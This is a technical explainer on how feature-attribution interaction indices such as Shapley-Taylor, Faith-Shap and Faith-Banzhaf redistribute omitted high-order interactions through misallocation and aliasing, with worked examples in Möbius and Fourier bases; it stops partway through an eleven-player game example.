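# What happens to high-order interactions when a model is explained with low-degree terms: misallocation and aliasing

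## What does a low-degree explanation keep, and what does it leave out?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as each word of a film review or each patch of a photograph, contributed to it. Some also score pairs and other small groups of parts. Many methods remove parts of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods that work this way, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used.

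A model can also respond to larger combinations, such as four words together, but an explanation that stops at pairs has no score for their joint effect. That effect still influences the scores the explanation does contain, through misallocation and aliasing. Distinguishing the two requires some notation.

### Masks and the value function

An input has $n$ features, and $N$ is the set of all of them. A *mask*, or *coalition* in game theory, is a choice of features to keep; the explanation method removes or replaces the rest. The replacement is often a placeholder token for text and may be a blur for images. Other methods average over plausible substitute values or train a separate model for every subset of features.

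For one fixed input, the *value function* $v(S)$ is the model's output, expressed as a single number, when only the features in $S$ remain. For a sentiment classifier, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm for finding interactions in long inputs, uses the model's raw score for the positive class. For a model that writes text, it uses how likely the model is to give its original answer when the input is masked. The mask $S = N$ keeps every feature and gives the *unmasked input*, which is the input being explained. Removing features in a different way changes the value function and possibly the explanation, but the two errors treated here arise even when the removal method is agreed on.

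The running example in *SPEX* is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which has six words and so $2^6 = 64$ possible masks. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) had earlier run the same sentence through a version of the language model BERT trained to judge film reviews. The output was +0.98, and it fell to −0.96 when "never" was masked. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative score on their own, but the pair had a large positive one. The pair's score measures an *interaction*, which is an effect of a group beyond what its smaller parts account for.

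Methods that score only single words attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails" here. Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Leave the other four words in place and vary only these two. Suppose the output is 0 with both masked, −0.5 with only "never" kept, −0.7 with only "fails" kept, and 0.9 with both. The interaction is then

$$0.9 - (-0.5) - (-0.7) + 0 = 2.1.$$

The Shapley value, the score behind SHAP, is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. With two features, this splits the interaction equally between them. "Never" gets −0.5 + 1.05 = 0.55 and "fails" gets −0.7 + 1.05 = 0.35. Both scores are positive, although each word alone lowers the output.

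With two words, one could print all four outputs, but twenty features already have more than a million masks. Kang and colleagues point out in *Learning to Understand* that for a prompt of 8,000 words, nobody could run the model $2^{8000}$ times or read the result. Any usable explanation has to be far shorter than the function it describes.

### Two ways to write the same function

The calculation that gave 2.1 is a *discrete derivative*. For a group $S$ and a background mask $T$ that shares no features with it,

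$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

For a pair this is $v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$. It equals zero when adding $j$ changes the output by the same amount whether or not $i$ is present. This value can change with the background $T$, since "never" and "fails" may combine differently when "impress" is removed. Getting one number per group therefore requires a rule for handling the background, and there are two standard ones.

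One choice is the empty background, with everything outside the group masked. This gives the *Möbius coefficient*:

$$a(S) = \Delta_S v(\emptyset) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a(T).$$

The second formula recovers the output on any mask by adding the coefficients of every group whose features are all present. Each coefficient is the weight of a *pure interaction*, a value function that is 1 when all features of the group are present and 0 otherwise.

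The other choice is to average over all backgrounds. Up to a scale factor, this gives the *Fourier coefficient*:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(T), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Here the building block is a parity function, which is +1 when an even number of the group's features are present and −1 when an odd number are. The average of $\Delta_S v(T)$ over all backgrounds equals $(-2)^{|S|} F(S)$, so a single feature that raises the output on average has a negative Fourier coefficient.

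Geneticists have the same two options when they study how mutations combine. They can measure interactions against one reference organism, the wild type, or average them over all genetic backgrounds. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* shows that both calculations are one-to-one maps of the same measurements, so neither loses information. Information is lost when someone fits fewer terms than there are measurements.

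The two bases differ in practice. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove that parity functions are orthonormal, so under random masks no parity function overlaps with another. Pure interactions do overlap, because whenever three features are all present, so are the three pairs among them. Computing a Möbius coefficient for ten features also means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so small errors in the outputs can accumulate, whereas the Fourier formula averages them. *SPEX* uses the Fourier basis for that reason.

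### One triple in both bases

Consider a model that responds only when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, so that $v$ is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. In the Möbius basis this takes a single coefficient of 1. For the Fourier basis, let $x_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, and let $\chi_i = (-1)^{x_i}$. Then $x_i = (1-\chi_i)/2$, and multiplying out gives

$$x_1x_2x_3 = \tfrac{1}{8}\left(1 - \chi_1 - \chi_2 - \chi_3 + \chi_1\chi_2 + \chi_1\chi_3 + \chi_2\chi_3 - \chi_1\chi_2\chi_3\right).$$

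| Group | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | +1/8 |
| Each single feature | 0 | −1/8 |
| Each pair | 0 | +1/8 |
| All three | 1 | −1/8 |

Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that a pure interaction of $d$ features needs all $2^d$ Fourier coefficients. Conversely, the parity function of three features has one nonzero Fourier coefficient, but all eight of its Möbius coefficients are nonzero: 1 for the empty group, −2 for each single feature, 4 for each pair and −8 for the triple.

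How much of a function counts as "high-order" depends on the basis. The triple above is purely third-order in the Möbius basis but mostly low-order in the Fourier basis. The squared Fourier coefficients, leaving out the constant, add up to the variance of the output over random masks. *HullProbe* (2026) uses this identity to split the behaviour of ship classifiers by order. For the triple, single features account for 3/7 of the variance, pairs for another 3/7, and the third-order term for 1/7.

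The highest order present does not depend on the basis. Each $x_i$ is a straight-line function of $\chi_i$, so a function with no Möbius coefficient above order $k$ has no Fourier coefficient above order $k$ either. But the weight is spread differently across the orders up to $k$ in each basis, so dropping the terms above a lower order removes a different part of the function.

### Cutting the description short

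*Truncation* means describing the value function using only terms up to a chosen order $k$. Truncating the triple at order two in the Möbius basis leaves no terms, so the description is 0 on every mask, including the unmasked input, where the true output is 1. The same truncation in the Fourier basis removes only $-\chi_1\chi_2\chi_3/8$, so the description is off by 1/8 on every mask and gives 7/8 on the unmasked input.

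People truncate explanations partly to make them readable, since a person can take in twenty scores but not a million. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) concede in *ProxySPEX*, a more efficient successor to SPEX, that interactions are harder to parse than single-feature scores. People also truncate because the number of groups with up to $k$ of $n$ features grows roughly as $n^k$, so an input of 1,000 words has about 167 million groups of three or fewer words.

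An explanation of order $k$ assigns a score $e(T)$ to each group of at most $k$ features. Added up over the groups present in a mask, the scores form a *surrogate*, a simpler function that stands in for $v$:

$$g(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le k} e(T).$$

$g$ generally cannot match $v$ on every mask. With 20 features and $k = 2$, $g$ has only 211 scores with which to reproduce the 1,048,576 outputs of $v$. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) therefore requires only approximate agreement, and the scores depend on how the masks are weighted.

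The accuracy of a low-degree approximation varies a great deal with the task. *SPEX* measures it by faithfulness, the share of the output's variance over random masks that the surrogate reproduces. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, least-squares fits of order one, two and three reached a faithfulness of 0.84, 0.96 and 0.99. On HotpotQA, where answering a question requires combining sentences from several articles, fits of the same orders reached 0.38, 0.63 and 0.77 for inputs of 8 to 15 sentences. This difference is roughly what one would expect if single words carry much of the sentiment of a short review while the answer to a HotpotQA question depends on several sentences at once.

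A first-order explanation scores each word separately, so it cannot show that several words matter together. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the trolley problem with an obvious right answer, which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave only 8% of the time. SHAP identified the two occurrences of "trolley" as the main cause, but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the prediction. SPEX found a strong interaction among four words (both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever"), and replacing all four with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero.

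Many explanations also have to meet a requirement that plain Möbius truncation breaks. *Efficiency* demands that all scores add up to the output on the unmasked input minus the output with everything masked:

$$\sum_{1 \le |T| \le k} e(T) = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

For the triple, the right-hand side is 1. The values that an efficient explanation of order two assigns to single features and pairs must therefore sum to 1, even though none of these has any effect without the rest of the triple. The Shapley-Taylor index (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*) assigns the whole total to the pairs, while Faith-Shap divides it between pairs and single features.

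### Misallocation and aliasing

*Misallocation* occurs when the rule of the index assigns an omitted interaction to smaller groups. It is easiest to see for linear indices, where the scores of a sum of two value functions are the sums of their scores. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works through the case of three features and an explanation of order two. The score of a pair is then the part that comes from its own pure interaction plus the share of the triple's interaction that the index assigns to it. More computing does not remove that share, because the definition of the index already assumes that every output is known. The Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.35 for "never" and "fails" used all four outputs, and each still contains half of the interaction.

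*Aliasing* mixes omitted terms into the estimated coefficients when the model's outputs on the chosen masks are not enough to separate them. In the two-word example, suppose the model is run only on the masks that keep neither word, only "never", and both words. Then "fails" is present exactly when the pair is present, so no calculation can separate the effect of the word from the effect of the pair. A first-order fit gives "fails" a score of −0.7 + 2.1 = 1.4. If the second mask had kept only "fails" instead, the fit would have added the whole interaction to the score for "never".

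| Masks evaluated | Score of "never" | Score of "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither word, "never" alone, both | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Neither word, "fails" alone, both | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| All four (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The first two rows come from the same model and sentence, but their signs are reversed. Both fits reproduce their three outputs perfectly, so the problem can't be detected from the fitting error. Adding the fourth output removes the ambiguity and gives an interaction of 2.1 and single-word Möbius coefficients of −0.5 and −0.7. With any number of features $n$, the outputs on all $2^n$ masks determine every coefficient exactly, which eliminates aliasing. Misallocation remains because a first-order explanation can only assign the 2.1 to the two individual words.

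For long inputs, nobody evaluates every mask, so the same score can contain both errors. The choice of masks matters as well as their number. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, fits first-order terms to a sample of masks, and the pairwise terms it omits can distort its estimates. The sample can be chosen so that each mask appears with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP then returns the same Shapley estimates as a fit that includes all the pairwise terms.

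## Where does the Shapley-Taylor index put interactions above its top order?

The choice of index determines where high-order interactions are misallocated. The Shapley-Taylor index assigns interactions larger than its top order $k$ entirely to groups of exactly $k$ features.

### Scores from random orderings

Dhamdhere and colleagues extend the random orderings behind the Shapley value from single features to groups. In each ordering, a group $S$ of at most $k$ features is scored by the discrete derivative $\Delta_S v(T)$. The background $T$ contains the features that come before every member of $S$ if $S$ has exactly $k$ features, and is empty if $S$ is smaller. The index $e(S)$ is the average of these scores over all orderings.

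The index measures a group smaller than $k$ against the empty background in every ordering, so the group gets its Möbius coefficient. When $k = 1$, there are no smaller groups, and the index is the Shapley value.

Take three features and $k = 2$. Feature 3 comes before both 1 and 2 in a third of all orderings, so the score of the pair {1, 2} is two thirds of its discrete derivative with feature 3 masked plus one third of its derivative with feature 3 present. The general formula for groups of size $k$ is

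$$e(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}.$$

Small backgrounds count for more than large ones, because the two features in a pair are seldom the last two in an ordering. With ten features and $k = 2$, the empty background has a weight of 1/5, and the background containing all eight other features has 1/45.

The sum runs over exponentially many backgrounds, so Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest averaging over a sample of orderings when $n$ is large. The scores in each ordering add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the sample average satisfies efficiency exactly, even if the individual scores are noisy.

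### The axiom and the shares it implies

Four of the index's axioms come from the Shapley value: linearity, efficiency, dummy and symmetry. *Dummy* means a feature that never interacts with the others gets only its own effect, and every larger group containing it gets zero. *Symmetry* means relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else.

These four axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely for single-feature scores, but from order two upwards more than one index satisfies them. Suppose the model outputs 1 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each single feature gets the same score $a$ and each pair the same score $b$, and efficiency requires only that $3a + 3b = 1$. Scores of 1/6 for every feature and pair satisfy this, and so do scores of 1/3 for each pair and 0 for each single feature.

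For a pure interaction among the features in $T$, the fifth axiom, *interaction distribution*, requires a score of zero for every proper subset of $T$ with fewer than $k$ members.

The shares now follow in a few steps. Let $T$ have $t$ features, with $t \ge k$. By the dummy axiom, any group with a member outside $T$ gets zero. Interaction distribution gives zero to every group smaller than $k$. That leaves the subsets of $T$ with exactly $k$ members, of which there are $\binom{t}{k}$. Symmetry makes their scores equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so each gets

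$$\frac{1}{\binom{t}{k}}.$$

The orderings give the same answer. In each ordering, the whole interaction goes to the $k$ members of $T$ that arrive last, because only that subset has all the other members of $T$ before it. Every size-$k$ subset of $T$ is equally likely to arrive last, so on average each receives an equal share.

| Features in the pure interaction ($t$) | Number of pairs | Share of each pair when $k = 2$ |
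|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 45 | 1/45 |

Linearity extends this to any value function. A group $S$ of size $k$ gets its own Möbius coefficient plus a share of every larger one that contains it:

$$e(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}}.$$

If an interaction among ten features has a coefficient of 1, the index splits it into 45 pair scores of about 0.02 each. Someone looking for large pair scores would probably miss it, although it changes the output as much as a single pair with a score of 1.

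*Distributing Synergy Functions* calls this kind of index "top-distributing" and compares it with Recursive Shapley, which is not top-distributing. Recursive Shapley has a different drawback, which is that it assigns part of a pair's interaction to single features even when the explanation includes terms for pairs.

### Why it is called a Taylor index

A Taylor series approximates a function at one point from its derivatives at another. Masks are all-or-nothing, so taking derivatives requires a smooth version of $v$. Suppose a random process keeps each feature independently with probability $p$, and let $g(p)$ be the expected output. Then $g(0) = v(\emptyset)$ and $g(1) = v(N)$, and expanding $g$ around $p = 0$ gives

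$$g(1) - g(0) = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{g^{(j)}(0)}{j!} + \int_0^1 \frac{(1-p)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\, g^{(k)}(p)\, dp.$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the term of order $j$ equals the sum of the scores of all groups of size $j$. The integral is the remainder after the first $k-1$ terms, and it equals the sum of the scores of all groups of size $k$.

For the pure interaction of three features, $g(p) = p^3$. With $k = 2$, the first-order term $g'(0)$ is zero and the remainder is

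$$\int_0^1 (1-p)\, 6p\, dp = 1,$$

which the index divides equally among the three pairs. An ordinary Taylor approximation would drop the remainder and accept the error. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps it, so its top-order scores are a different kind of quantity from the others. Below order $k$, each score is a derivative at the fully masked input. At order $k$, the scores collect all effects of order $k$ and above.

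### A model with one three-way term

Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the index with the model

$$v = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3,$$

where $x_i$ again marks the presence of feature $i$. Each feature adds 1 on its own, and all three together add a further $c$. At order two, the index gives 1 to each single feature and $c/3$ to each pair. The other orders show how the three-way term moves as the explanation gets longer:

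| Order of explanation | Each single feature | Each pair | The triple | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | $1 + c/3$ | no score | no score | $3 + c$ |
| 2 | 1 | $c/3$ | no score | $3 + c$ |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | $c$ | $3 + c$ |

All three explanations match the model on the unmasked input. The order-two surrogate is also exact when at most one feature is present, since it uses the true single effects. But with two features present, it gives $2 + c/3$, while the model gives 2. If $c$ is 6, the surrogate gives 4.

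### The older Shapley interaction index

Game theorists already had an index for groups, the *Shapley interaction index*. Roubens and Grabisch (1999) derived it in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* from linearity, dummy, symmetry and a recursive axiom. For a pair, the recursive axiom sets the score to the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent.

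This index also has a definition by random orderings. It fuses the members of $S$ into one artificial player, shuffles that player among the remaining features, and takes the discrete derivative of $S$ at whatever comes before it:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T).$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, write the pair score as an average that weights every background size equally. With ten features, each size from zero to eight gets a weight of 1/9, whereas the Shapley-Taylor weights fall from 1/5 at size zero to 1/45 at size eight.

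A ten-way interaction only affects a pair's derivative when the other eight features are all present, so the older index gives it more weight. A pure interaction of $t$ features adds $1/(t-s+1)$ to the score of each subset of $s$ of those features (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*). For pairs this is 1/2 when $t = 3$, 1/3 when $t = 4$ and 1/9 when $t = 10$. The pair scores then add up to $t/2$ times the interaction, or five times when $t = 10$. The index fails efficiency because its single-feature scores are the Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output difference.

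In the model with the three-way term, each pair gets $c/2$. To make the total come out right, Dhamdhere and colleagues take each feature's Shapley value and subtract half of every pair score that involves it:

$$\left(1 + \frac{c}{3}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2} + \frac{c}{2}\right) = 1 - \frac{c}{6}.$$

Their paper gives $1 - c/3$, which is an arithmetic slip, because the scores would then add up to $3 + c/2$ instead of $3 + c$. Their point still holds, but for a larger interaction. Every single-feature effect is negative once $c$ exceeds 6, rather than 3 as the paper states, even though each feature on its own raises the output by 1.

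SHAP interaction values still use this subtraction, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes them as exactly computable for tree ensembles. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, generalise the subtraction to higher orders as n-Shapley values. They also show that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap return identical scores when the function has no interactions above the chosen order. So if exact scores from these indices differ on an input, the whole difference comes from interactions above that order.

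### The majority function

The second example is the majority function, which is 1 when at least half of the $n$ features are present and 0 otherwise. With more than two features, no feature reaches the threshold alone, so every single-feature score is zero. Symmetry and efficiency then give each pair $2/(n(n-1))$. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it reasonable that all the credit goes to pairs, since the function is "all about interaction".

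The older Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues also added up its scores over groups of all sizes and found that the total alternates in sign and grows in magnitude without limit as $n$ increases. They consider both results weaknesses of the index.

The three-feature case explains the pair scores. Written as pure interactions, the function is

$$v = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3.$$

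The output is 1 whenever at least two features are present. When all three are present, the pairs add up to 3 and the last term brings the total back to 1. The Shapley-Taylor index adds a third of −2 to each pair's own coefficient of 1, giving 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The older index adds half of −2, giving 1 − 1 = 0.

A score of 1/3 is easier to defend than zero, but I would not infer much from it. A model that needs all three features gets the same scores, zero for each single feature and 1/3 for each pair, even though the two models give opposite outputs whenever exactly two features are present.

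The same coincidence occurs for any larger $n$. When the features are interchangeable and none has an effect alone, the order-two scores depend only on the output with all features present.

### Mixed pair scores and the empty background

Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order scores are "reductive", since a pair's score reflects larger interactions as well as the pair's own. They argue that this is unavoidable when an explanation stops at pairs but must still add up to the total, and that the Shapley value does the same to single features. Efficiency forces the omitted interactions to go somewhere, but the fifth axiom sends all of them to the top order. Whether this redistribution is a fault depends on what the scores are for. Raising $k$ reduces it but makes the explanation longer. With 20 features, going from order two to order three increases the number of scores from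 210 to 1,350.

"The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index" applies the index to a convolutional network that rates film reviews. In a sentence ending "won't be disappointed", the pair of words expressing the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. An order-two explanation mixes the effect of the two words alone with the effects of larger groups that contain them, so it cannot show how much of the 0.778 comes from each.

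Tsai and colleagues object to the other half of the rule, which computes scores below the top order using only the empty background. They think the index "inordinately favors" the top order as a result. In an order-two explanation of "Her acting never fails to impress", the score of "never" would be the change in output from unmasking "never" while every other word stays masked. This score takes little compute and no larger interaction can distort it, but it may have little to do with the word's effect in a real review.

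*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses the order-two index to divide a neuron's output among features found by a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a neural network's internal activity into features across several layers. The neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Suppose three features contribute 3, −2 and −2. Their single scores are 3, 0 and 0, because the output cannot fall below zero. The negative features have an effect only when the first is present, and the pair that each forms with the first gets −5/3. The pair of negative features gets +1/3, its share of a three-way coefficient of 1, even though the neuron outputs zero whenever the first feature is absent.

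Since the scores must add up to the total, the pair scores must also offset the excess whenever the single effects sum to more than that total. Tsai and colleagues give an extreme example, an eleven-player game in which every Shapley-Taylor score is zero.

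## How do Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf spread omitted interactions over smaller groups?

The scores in that game are all zero even though most teams of players earn something. Tsai and colleagues avoid this result by dropping the axiom that assigns omitted interactions to the top order. They choose the scores whose surrogate comes closest to the value function over all masks. Their two indices, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, differ only in how they weight the masks. Both spread an omitted interaction over groups of every size up to the top order, and some of the shares are negative.

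### Scores from a weighted fit

Tsai and colleagues choose all the scores $e(T)$ of an order-$k$ explanation together, including a constant $e(\emptyset)$ for the empty group, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S) \Big( v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le k} e(T) \Big)^2,$$

where $\mu(S)$ is the weight of mask $S$. The sum covers every mask, so there is no aliasing here.

Faith-Banzhaf gives all masks the same weight. Faith-Shap uses the weights

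$$\mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \quad \text{for } 1 \le |S| \le n-1,$$

and infinite weight on the empty mask and the full mask. An infinite weight means that the surrogate has to match the output exactly there. The constant is then $v(\emptyset)$, and the scores satisfy efficiency. Among the remaining masks, those that keep or remove only a few features count most. With eleven features, a mask that keeps one feature has 126 times the weight of a mask that keeps five.

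At order one, the Faith-Shap fit returns the Shapley value, and KernelSHAP relies on this fact. The Faith-Banzhaf fit returns the *Banzhaf value*, the change in output from adding a feature, averaged equally over all masks of the other features.

*Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, by Hammer and Holzman, shows that, at order one, a fit with equal weights breaks the dummy axiom if it must match the function exactly on the empty and full feature sets. To make the total come out right, the fit shifts every feature's score by the same amount, even for features that do nothing. In the paper's example, a sixth variable with no effect on the function gets a score of −1/12.

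Tsai and colleagues prove that the Shapley weights are the only ones for which the fit satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Equal weights are the only choice if a rule about merging features replaces efficiency. At order one, this rule requires that when two features always appear together as a single unit, the unit's score is the sum of their separate scores.

### An older approximation problem

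Most of this mathematics is older than explainable AI. A value function is a *pseudo-Boolean function*, which assigns a number to each setting of $n$ on/off variables. In the early 1960s, engineers who designed switching circuits were fitting linear functions to pseudo-Boolean functions whose output is also on or off. In the 1980s, the economist Abraham Charnes and his colleagues showed that the Shapley value is the best linear fit under a particular set of weights.

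Hammer and Holzman solved the equal-weight problem for orders one and two in 1992. They proved that the best fit of order $k$ is the only function of that order whose discrete derivatives have the same averages as the original's for every group of up to $k$ variables. They compared this to a Taylor expansion, whose derivatives match the original's at one point rather than on average. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens extended the solution to any order in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* in 2000. Faith-Banzhaf is their formula under a new name, as Tsai and colleagues acknowledge. Tsai and colleagues add the solution for the Shapley weights above order one and the axioms that single it out.

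The fit also works when masks keep some features more often than others. Guoli Ding and colleagues solved it for masks that keep each feature $i$ independently with its own probability $p_i$. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, used that solution to define an interaction index, in which a group's score is its coefficient in the best fit whose order equals the group's size. One of their examples is the three-feature majority function, which is 1 when at least two features are present. The pair {1, 2} scores $1 - 2p_3$, which is −0.6 if the masks keep feature 3 with probability 0.8 and +0.6 if they keep it with probability 0.2. The score is negative when feature 3 is usually present because either of the other two then completes a majority and the second is redundant, and positive when feature 3 is usually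 absent because a majority then needs both. The sign of a fitted score can therefore depend on the mask probabilities even when the function stays the same.

### The closed forms and their alternating sign

Neither index requires anyone to solve the fit numerically if the Möbius coefficients $a(T)$ are known. For Faith-Banzhaf,

$$e(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|} \sum_{T \supset S,\; |T|>k} \binom{|T|-|S|-1}{k-|S|} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{|T|-|S|} a(T),$$

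and for Faith-Shap, when $S$ is not empty,

$$e(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|}\, \frac{|S|}{k+|S|} \binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{T \supset S,\; |T|>k} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\, a(T).$$

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf both give each group its own Möbius coefficient plus a share of every omitted interaction that contains it. Kim and Lee (2026), who present *TT-FSI*, a fast algorithm for computing Faith-Shap exactly, call the added shares a correction term. The shares depend on the sizes of the groups but not on the number of features $n$, so adding irrelevant features to the input does not change the result.

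The factor $(-1)^{k-|S|}$ makes the shares alternate in sign from one group size to the next. In an order-two explanation, a positive omitted interaction raises the scores of pairs and lowers the scores of single features. Faith-Banzhaf also raises the constant, while Faith-Shap fixes it at $v(\emptyset)$.

A pure interaction of features 1, 2 and 3 shows where the signs come from. Under equal weights, the surrogate must reproduce the average discrete derivative of every pair, every single feature and the empty group. We can then solve for the scores in order, from the largest groups to the smallest.

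- The discrete derivative of the pair {1, 2} is 1 when feature 3 is present and 0 when it is absent, so its average is 1/2. The surrogate has no larger terms that could contribute, and the pair's score is 1/2.
- Adding feature 1 changes the output only when features 2 and 3 are both present, which is the case in a quarter of the masks, so its average effect is 1/4. But feature 1 belongs to two pairs, and each pair term already adds 1/2 in half of the masks. Together they account for an average effect of 1/2, so the score of feature 1 has to be 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.
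- The average output is 1/8. The pair terms contribute 3/8 on average and the single-feature terms −3/8, which leaves 1/8 for the constant.

The pair terms take effect when only two features are present, whereas the omitted interaction requires all three. The negative single-feature terms lower the surrogate's output to compensate.

Grabisch and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive the general formula for larger interactions. The share of an omitted interaction $T$ that goes to a smaller group $S$ comes from an alternating sum of binomial coefficients, with one term for each order from $|S|$ up. If the explanation included every order up to $|T|$, the sum would cancel to zero and nothing would need redistributing. Stopping at order $k$ leaves a remainder with the sign of the last included term, $(-1)^{k-|S|}$.

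### Shares of one interaction at order two

For a pure interaction of $t$ features with a coefficient of 1, the Faith-Shap formula gives each pair inside it

$$\frac{2}{4} \cdot \frac{\binom{t-1}{2}}{\binom{t+1}{4}} = \frac{6}{t(t+1)}.$$

The $t(t-1)/2$ pairs together receive $3(t-1)/(t+1)$. Efficiency requires the pairs and the single features to add up to 1, so each single feature gets

$$\frac{1}{t}\left(1 - \frac{3(t-1)}{t+1}\right) = -\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}.$$

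The Faith-Banzhaf shares are $1/2^{t-2}$ for each pair, $-(t-2)/2^{t-1}$ for each single feature and $(t-1)(t-2)/2^{t+1}$ for the constant.

| Features in the interaction | Faith-Shap, pair | Faith-Shap, single | Faith-Banzhaf, pair | Faith-Banzhaf, single | Faith-Banzhaf, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 3/10 | −1/5 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/16 |
| 5 | 1/5 | −1/5 | 1/8 | −3/16 | 3/16 |

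As $t$ grows, the Faith-Shap pair scores add up to nearly 3 and the single-feature scores to nearly −2. With six or more features, each negative single-feature score is larger in magnitude than each positive pair score. Someone who sorts the explanation by magnitude would then first see single features that seem harmful, although the model's only term is a positive interaction.

The case $t = 3$ is small enough to check by hand. With three features, the Shapley weights of the six masks between empty and full are all equal. By symmetry, every single feature gets the same score $x$ and every pair the same score $y$. The exact match on the full mask requires $3x + 3y = 1$, so $y = 1/3 - x$. The true output is 0 on all six intermediate masks. The surrogate gives $x$ on the three masks that keep one feature, and $2x + y = x + 1/3$ on the three that keep two. The fit therefore minimises

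$$3x^2 + 3\left(x + \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $x = -1/6$, which gives $y = 1/2$. The surrogate is exact on the empty and full masks. It is 1/6 too low when one feature is present and 1/6 too high when two are.

The Faith-Banzhaf surrogate is off by exactly 1/8 on every mask. It gives 1/8 with no features, −1/8 with one, 1/8 with two and 7/8 with all three. Truncating the Fourier expansion of the triple gave the same values earlier because, as Kang and colleagues note in *SPEX*, Faith-Banzhaf scores are the Möbius coefficients of the function that remains after dropping all Fourier terms above order $k$.

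Over the eight masks, the squared errors add up to 1/8 for Faith-Banzhaf and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. The total is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor, which gives each pair 1/3 and is wrong only when two features are present. Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest total because it is fitted to minimise this sum, but it gets the unmasked input wrong. Faith-Shap matches the output there but has a larger total error.

### The three-way term again

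In the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, Faith-Shap at order two gives each pair $c/2$ and each single feature

$$1 - \frac{c}{6}.$$

These scores match those from the older Shapley interaction index after it is corrected to satisfy efficiency. They turn negative once $c$ exceeds 6, so on this model Faith-Shap has the same defect that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised in the corrected index. The two methods agree for three-way interactions but not for larger ones. For a pure four-way interaction, the corrected index gives 1/3 to each pair and −1/4 to each single feature, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5.

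With $c = 6$, Faith-Shap gives each single feature a score of 0 and each pair a score of 3. Its surrogate then outputs 0 when one feature is present, where the model outputs 1, and 3 when two are present, where the model outputs 2. The Shapley-Taylor surrogate is exact with one feature present but outputs 4 with two. Faith-Shap therefore has a smaller error than Shapley-Taylor on masks with two features and a larger error on masks with one.

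Under Faith-Banzhaf, the single-feature scores are $1 - c/4$, so they turn negative sooner, once $c$ exceeds 4.

### The eleven-player game

Tsai and colleagues make their case against Shapley-Taylor with a game about eleven people working on a task. The task needs at least two people. Each person contributes 1 to the payoff, and each pair has a probability $p$ of failing to cooperate, which costs 1:

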